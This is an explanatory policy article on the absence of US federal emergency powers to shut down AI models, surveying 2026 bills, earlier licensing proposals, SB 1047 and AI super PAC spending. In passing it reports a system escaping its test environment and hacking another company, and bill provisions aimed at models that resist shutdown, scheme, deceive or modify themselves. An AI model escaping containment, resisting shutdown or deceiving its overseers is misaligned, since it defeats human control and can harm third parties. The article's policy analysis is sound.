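# Why the United States has no law giving the government emergency powers over AI

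## What an AI emergency power would be, and what US law has now

An emergency power over artificial intelligence (AI) is legal authority for a named government official to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system immediately, before any court has ruled on the order. US officials already have such powers over other hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the area. As of early December 2026, no federal statute gave anyone a similar power over AI.

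Members of Congress proposed several such laws in 2026, most with sponsors from both parties. The proposals cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the orders would apply to the developer, the company that trains the model. Two events that summer made the subject more urgent. In June the Commerce Department restricted two models from the developer Anthropic, and in July a system built on models from its competitor OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

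### The parts of an emergency power

Explicit AI emergency authority means a statutory power, written for AI, that lets a named official order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system in an emergency. We call it explicit because a president can also try to control a model under an older law written for another purpose. Drafters of an explicit power must decide who can issue an order, under what conditions, what it can require, how long it lasts, who can review it, and the penalty for disobeying it. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), differ on nearly all of these points.

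The deciding official would be the Secretary of Homeland Security under the first bill, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, and the Secretary of Commerce under the second. Commerce exists partly to promote American business, which might make its secretary slow to act against a large American company. But it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, so it has staff who could judge whether a warning is real.

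An emergency power is limited mainly by the condition that triggers it. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident" that has already occurred, while the FRONTIER Act requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of mass casualties or very large damage. An event is easier to prove than a risk, but an official who has to wait for one may act too late to prevent some harms. For example, if a model has already given someone a weapon design, that person still has the design after the model is shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this problem by counting some warning signs as incidents, such as a model's interference with an instruction to shut down.

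An official might order a complete shutdown or something less severe, such as cutting off particular users, slowing the system or disabling one capability. A drafter also has to decide whether the power covers models that a developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act goes further here, because it covers development and internal use as well as release. Neither approach can do much about a model whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are already publicly available to download, because copies will keep running even if the developer fully obeys the order.

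Under the FRONTIER Act, a first, provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order, so a developer would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to end it.

Under both bills, courts can review the order only after it takes effect. That timing makes it an emergency order. If the government had to convince a judge first, the law would give it a right to sue, and the model would keep running while the judge considered the case.

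Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be roughly fifteen times that daily revenue. The multiple would be much smaller for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower maximum fine, $10 million per violation per day, but adds up to ten years in prison for a person who willfully violates an order.

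### Licensing, bans and reporting duties

Other kinds of AI law, such as licensing, can sound similar to an emergency power. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until the government approves, whereas under an emergency power a model stays available until an official acts. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside organizations that assess the largest developers, but it would not require a license for any model.

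Under an outright ban, no official decides whether a particular emergency exists, because Congress has decided in advance for a whole class of systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Reporting duties only give the government information. California, for example, could require a developer to disclose a dangerous failure and still have no means of stopping the model. But an emergency power depends on such duties, because officials cannot respond to an incident they don't know about. The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time in an emergency. If a developer took all 15 days, the department could issue an order sooner only if it learned of the incident some other way.

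A fourth kind of rule would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc described the AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as a rule of this kind. The company would decide whether to use the mechanism unless the same law also let an official order its use. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the mechanism and give an official that power.

### What the law offered in December 2026

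Congress had enacted very little AI law. In its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe listed only one enacted measure as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and does not cover shutting down models. The tracker is selective, so it cannot show on its own that Congress had enacted no emergency power over AI, but later evidence also suggests it had not. At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the newest proposal was an outline without bill text.

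A president who wanted to stop a model would therefore have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, its rules that restrict giving foreign persons access to listed technology. Those rules do not cover American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest. Those conditions poorly fit an American company's model in an American data center. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president give government orders priority over a manufacturer's other orders and direct scarce materials. Congress designed that law to get things made,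 so using it to stop a model from running would reverse its purpose. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations in a national emergency and wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war. Because it applies to networks, using it against one model could cut off many people who had never used the model.

### The route from bill to law

After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee. A committee chair who favors a bill schedules a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. Most bills never get a markup,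 and no one is required to give a reason.

A bill that clears committee still needs time on the House floor, which the majority party's leaders control. Members can force a floor vote with a discharge petition, but a majority of the House must sign it. So a bill can have enough supporters to pass and still never come to a vote.

In the Senate, the main obstacle is ending debate, which takes 60 of the 100 senators for an ordinary bill. Neither party held 60 seats in the 119th Congress, which sat in 2025 and 2026. A bill can pass faster by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection blocks it. Kennedy tried this in September 2026 and failed, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

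Both chambers must pass the same text of a bill, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. By August 2026, several AI bills had passed only one chamber. According to Steptoe's tracker, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, on January 13. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package with rules for chatbots that minors use, on June 29. Neither had become law when Steptoe updated the list.

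Sponsors of a stalled bill often try to attach its text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress has to enact. They usually choose the annual defense authorization. Leaders and committee chairs who oppose the text can keep it out, but the defense bill will almost certainly pass, and a president is unlikely to veto it over one provision.

Every unpassed bill dies when a Congress ends, which for the 119th Congress is on January 3, 2027. Sponsors must then reintroduce their bills, which need a new committee referral. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wanted Congress to pass it before then, in the lame-duck session after the November election.

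The main proposals are of different kinds. The oldest in the table is a bill for a federal program to evaluate AI risks, which PYMNTS reported in *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). The most recent is the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

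| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Who would decide | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk evaluation bill | September 2025 | Sens. Hawley (R-Mo.) and Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Secretary of Energy, who would run the program | No emergency needed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 23, 2026 | Reps. Lieu (D-Calif.) and Moran (R-Texas) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
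| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Trahan (D-Mass.) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Emergency Button Act | September 2026 | Sen. Kennedy (R-La.) | — | Reported as a duty to build a shutdown mechanism |
| Superintelligence ban | September 2026 | Sen. Sanders (I-Vt.) | Congress, in advance | No emergency needed |
| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | November 19, 2026 | Reps. Jacobs (D-Calif.), Maloy (R-Utah) and Beyer (D-Va.) | Not named in the announcement | "Serious and immediate danger" |

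### Five explanations for the missing law

The most familiar explanation is industry opposition. Technology companies lobby against rules they dislike, and their investors can finance super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Stanciuc reported, however, that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. Even so, a company can support slowing down in general while opposing every particular bill.

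Another explanation is partisanship, though it may explain the president's position better than it explains Congress. On this account, AI safety became a partisan cause after 2024, and Republicans came to hear "safety" as a word for regulation that would hold back American companies. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. But Republicans sponsor or cosponsor every proposal in the table except Sanders's ban, and the table lists no Democratic sponsor for Kennedy's.

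The third explanation is competition with China, because halting an American model would let Chinese developers catch up. This argument is stronger against a ban or a licensing system, which would slow every American developer, than against a temporary order to one company about one model.

The fourth is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, also limits what states may require of developers. Lieu and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. An emergency power that most members might accept can therefore stall because it is in the same bill as a preemption clause that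 many of them reject. But the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no general preemption clause, had not advanced either.

The last explanation is congressional gridlock, which would stop an AI bill regardless of its content. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. When a reporter asked Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, about AI that week, he pointed to unfinished work on the budget and election security. It is hard to dispute that gridlock matters, but it is easy to blame too much on it, given that the same Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

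## Bills to license or ban advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, almost three years before the AI Kill Switch Act, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most capable AI models. The two led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Their proposal was a framework, or outline, for a later bill. It applied licensing to "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and to models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). An independent oversight body would run the licensing system.

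Licensing had serious support at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended it to the same subcommittee in May 2023. In June the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a House committee that the country might need a new organization to license AI software.

The framework's other four parts covered legal liability for harms, national security and foreign competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children, and none of them was an emergency power. A body that grants licenses can usually revoke them, so it might have been able to stop a dangerous model, but the senators would first have had to write a revocation procedure into a bill. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023.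 He and Hawley never introduced a licensing bill based on the framework.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete draft bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It was model legislation, which an outside group drafts in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of systems at the second level would have had to test them every month. At the third level, a developer would have needed separate permits for its hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and deployment, and would have had to reapply for each new model or substantial change. Panels of three agency judges would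 have decided applications within 60 days.

Section 16 would have given the government emergency powers once the president declared an emergency over a national security risk from AI. The government could then have suspended permits, stopped work on frontier AI, required safety precautions, seized model weights, limited access to hardware and imposed a general moratorium. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent of the moratorium, because their orders would go to individual developers. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would have committed a felony. Mowshowitz said the draft's felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison, while the FRONTIER Act's maximum is 10 years.

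People who had read the draft gave different accounts of how long an emergency could last. Mowshowitz read the limit as one year unless Congress extended it. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, complained in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that a critic had put the duration at six months, although the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. The two accounts are compatible if the agency's head could act alone for two months and the president could then continue the emergency for up to a year. That arrangement would have let the government act quickly without leaving an appointed official in charge for long.

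Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts rarely allow it. The objection depends on treating a model as speech, and it applies most directly to the permits, because nobody could release a high-concern model until the agency approved it.

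Mowshowitz thought many of the draft's requirements were too strict or too vague, but he defended the emergency section. He argued that if a president concluded that an AI system was an imminent and extreme danger, it would make no sense to wait for Congress to pass a law. He disliked states of emergency, but he disliked it more when a government took the same action and called it something else. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 is arguably an example.

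The draft had no congressional sponsors when the Center released it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center later wrote a successor, the Responsible AI Act.

In April 2024, four senators published a framework for a narrower plan. They were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presented the framework as a way to keep foreign adversaries and other bad actors from using advanced AI to cause widespread harm. The framework covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, but not loss of control, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop.

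The framework became the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. The bill would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models' safeguards against those misuses. Its sponsors introduced it about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, which left no realistic time for a hearing or a vote. The bill expired with that Congress, and Romney, its lead sponsor, left the Senate the same day.

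### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on September 29, 2025, with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, which dropped licensing as an immediate requirement. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a program to test advanced AI systems, partly in classified settings. Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would, and would look for signs of scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system.

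The program would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, which is why developers train such models on many thousands of chips at once. Such a threshold is easy to check but can miss newer models that reach the same ability with less computing. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after both chambers passed a resolution approving it and the resolution became law, so updating the threshold would be about as hard as passing a bill.

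A developer above the threshold would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary whatever material the program needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Deployment here means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing a model for free download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

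Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as requiring government testing before a model reaches the market. That is roughly right, but the text does not let the Secretary block a model because it did badly in the tests. A developer would lose the right to deploy by refusing to cooperate. If testers found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they would write a report for the developer and recommend ways to contain the danger. The developer could still release the model, provided it had cooperated. However, the bill does not specify when a developer has participated enough to go ahead, so a slow department might delay a release without refusing it.

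The bill also gives nobody the power to issue an emergency order. It defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and even a significant erosion of healthy labor markets. But the definition only determines what the testers collect data on, and no official could order a shutdown in response to such an incident.

The bill would mainly gather evidence for a later law, with unusually heavy fines for companies that refuse to supply it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and then update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for handling artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalization, or government ownership. The program would end after seven years unless Congress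 renewed it.

The bill conflicted with the White House's preference for minimal regulation, as PYMNTS noted. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, showed no further action as of June 2026. By then the bill had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican.

### The ban on artificial superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on September 3, 2026, and published the text on September 23. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

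*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system qualifies if it meets either one. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a stricter definition, with three conditions that a system must meet together: it must be able to work alone for long periods, match people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

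The Sanders–Casar ban extends to systems that are not yet superintelligent. The bill prohibits any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) listed others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even if it is deployed only inside the company that made it.

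For advanced systems without a banned trait, the pause would last until the new department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, a process similar to the licensing system that Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

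The most damaging objection came from the libertarian magazine Reason. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, compared the bill's list of traits with the sponsors' press release, in which Sanders and Casar wrote that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. If the sponsors were right about current models, their bill would make those models illegal. Because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, a developer could commit a crime without intending to break the law.

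Schlangen also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. He wrote that people could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

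Casar had addressed a broader version of this complaint when he introduced the bill. He told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That answers the complaint for specialized programs, such as one that reads X-rays, but does little to answer it for the general-purpose models that the largest developers already sell, which are the ones Schlangen had in mind. The sponsors might accept restrictions on those models, since they presented the abilities of current models as a reason to act. But the bill would then ban many of the most advanced existing models as well as a future technology, which its title does not make obvious.

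Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower prices for families (ITIF, 2026). This is a good reason to be wary of a permanent ban, but it would be a weaker argument against an order that stopped one model for 45 days.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a more measured approach, though he told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously.

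The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thought it might attract some Republican support. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, so the drafters of the new bill would have to decide how much AI assistance in research is too much.

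### Why the sponsors asked for more than an emergency power

Hawley is a conservative populist and Sanders is a democratic socialist, but both wanted the government to intervene before a dangerous model reached the public. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that Sanders also agreed with Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, in opposing data centers. Hawley and Sanders did not produce a joint bill, however. Sanders was not a cosponsor of Hawley's bill in June 2026, and he wrote his own three months later.

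An emergency power would not have met Hawley's or Sanders's concerns. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill treats damage to labor markets as a kind of AI incident, and a shutdown order is a poor remedy for gradual job losses across thousands of companies. Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligent system could act independently of human control. If so, the system might no longer obey a shutdown order by the time an emergency arose. Someone who believes this will want to prevent such a system from existing, and will see an emergency power as useful only against weaker models.

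Few members of Congress seem to have wanted an emergency power in any form in 2024, and this probably hurt the chances of a modest bill more than these larger demands did. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) is the best evidence that the demands did harm, because it put an emergency power inside a permit system that critics attacked as unconstitutional. The permits may have put some members off, but *Model Legislation* invited congressional offices to use any part of the text, so a member could have introduced the emergency section alone. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act came more than two years later.

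A marked shift in the debate better explains the timing of the 2026 bills. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traced the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The change was most noticeable in the statements of Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI. Both House bills followed in July, six weeks before the proposed Sanders–Casar ban was announced, so they cannot have been a reaction to it.

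The ban could still have helped the narrower bills afterward by making a temporary order look moderate. Steinhauser's request for something more measured is consistent with this, but it is only one statement, he did not tie it to a particular bill, and the AI Kill Switch Act stayed in committee. There is also little sign that the ban hurt the narrower bills. Cappelletti observed on the day the text came out that Congress had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules, so the difficulty predated the ban. On this evidence, the licensing and prohibition bills probably made little difference to the narrower ones.

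The FRONTIER Act kept part of the licensing idea in its licensed assessors. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), an assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then consider an emergency order.

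## Industry opposition: California's SB 1047 and the AI super PACs

AI companies' first big fight over a shutdown rule was in California. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Within a year, some of the bill's opponents were putting tens of millions of dollars into congressional elections. People who blame industry opposition for the lack of a federal emergency power can cite both episodes, though neither was a fight over such a power.

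### The shutdown clause

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivative, such as a copy or a version someone had trained further, but only where the developer controlled them.

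The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer who was training or running a model on them.

SB 1047 would not have let any state official order a shutdown. The developer would have decided when to shut down a model, and if it broke the law, the attorney general could have sued for damages, penalties or an injunction. The state could have stopped a model only by persuading a judge, which made the bill closer to Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act than to an emergency power. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act.

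SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30 percent. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the cap on a first fine would have been about $10 million, half the maximum fine for one day under the AI Kill Switch Act. The attorney general could have sought these penalties only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

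Legislators had changed the clause several times by then. An early draft on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex exempted a developer from the shutdown duty if it determined that its model had no hazardous capability. A committee of the California State Assembly later proposed removing that exemption, and the final text does not include it. After makers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers, Wiener also made explicit that a shutdown covered only what the developer controlled.

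The industry won a considerably weaker bill before the final vote. In August, State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted further amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested in a July letter. They eliminated a planned regulatory division and the criminal penalties for lying to it. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before anyone was hurt.

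### Who opposed it, and why Newsom vetoed it

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that Congress should regulate the safety of frontier models and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Wiener answered that Kwon had not criticized a single provision of the bill. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage such releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with the models. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would burden start-ups.

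Some politicians who generally favored regulating technology companies also opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats in the U.S. House asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed it separately. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, thought the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill's requirements. She was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which received the FRONTIER Act two years later.

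The industry was not united, however. After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk called the decision tough but said California should probably pass the bill. The bill could have regulated both Anthropic and Musk's AI company, xAI.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. He thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Washington Examiner's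 *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024).

Newsom did not criticize the shutdown clause, so if his stated reasons were his real ones, a weaker clause would not have saved the bill. He may have had other reasons. He noted near the start of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California (2024)). The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)).

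A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. Wiener had left out the shutdown duty, but he had also dropped the annual audits and the new liability for catastrophic harm, which companies had disliked too. SB 53's passage therefore doesn't show that the shutdown duty alone had been the obstacle to SB 1047.

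### Objections to a shutdown duty

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded open-weight model if they feared that someone could delete it. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. The bill's supporters replied that a developer would have to shut down only the copies it controlled, so nobody's downloaded copy was at risk.

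They were right about the text, but the bill had to rely on a different rule for open-weight models, which prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke this rule, even if the harm came from a copy on someone else's computer. A company like Meta probably had more to fear from that rule than from the shutdown clause.

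Another objection was that suddenly switching off a model could do serious damage if a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks depended on it. Supporters could answer that the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but not to do so at the first sign of trouble, and that developers had to take disruption to infrastructure into account. Developers also regularly retire old models, and their customers manage the change.

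But customers cope partly because they get notice, which an emergency would not allow. SB 1047 did not require developers to arrange a substitute for customers, and it required them to consider only disruptions to critical infrastructure. This objection is stronger against an emergency power, because a federal official will usually know less than the developer about who depends on a model. A limited order could avoid some of the damage.

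Companies also worried about liability. The bill did not define "promptly" or say what would justify a shutdown. The state might sue a developer that shut down a model too late, and customers might sue one that did so unnecessarily. Supporters pointed out that reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. The bill also listed factors for a court to consider, such as whether a developer's safety plan was worse than those of companies with comparable models.

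That would have helped a developer predict the outcome of a suit by the state, but the bill didn't protect the developer from suits by its customers. An emergency order could be safer for the company in this respect, because contracts often excuse a party from doing what the government has forbidden. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore prefer a binding order to California's approach, which left the decision to the company.

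### The super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes it as wanting light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its organizers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that had spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and claimed credit for his defeat. Such campaigns are meant partly to frighten other politicians.

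Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker the writer Molly White runs using Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, put the lead committee's receipts at $75.1 million. Almost all of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network spent $37.6 million on ads and other direct campaigning in 50 races, through one arm that backs Democrats, another that backs Republicans and a third, added late, that backs supporters of data centers.

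The network itself said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised much more, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The public cannot check that total because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The Intercept reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

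The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Anthropic's employees could give directly to the super PACs. Transformer's *Public First* (2026), a page in another tracker based on FEC filings, lists $1 million from Amodei and nearly as much from a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

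Safety advocates also have a disclosure problem. By Transformer's figures, Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. None of that could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, so it came from other donors, most of whose names are not public. Anthropic's condition may also matter less than it appears, since a gift that pays for a group's other work frees up money for elections.

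Meta concentrated on the states instead. Its American Technology Excellence Project backs state candidates from both parties, and the company said it was investing "tens of millions" in it, according to OODA Loop's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. Meta also has a California committee. In June 2026, an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed both committees as dormant, although the national one had $45 million. Meta was more active through smaller committees in Texas and Illinois. It may have wanted to prevent another SB 1047, but money for state races is weak evidence about why Congress did not pass an emergency power.

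### The races and who won

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, using White's data). Of that, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans (White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*), and much of the difference came from one primary.

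In June, Alex Bores ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. As a state legislator, he had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million for him, about four-fifths of its spending on candidates (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026)).

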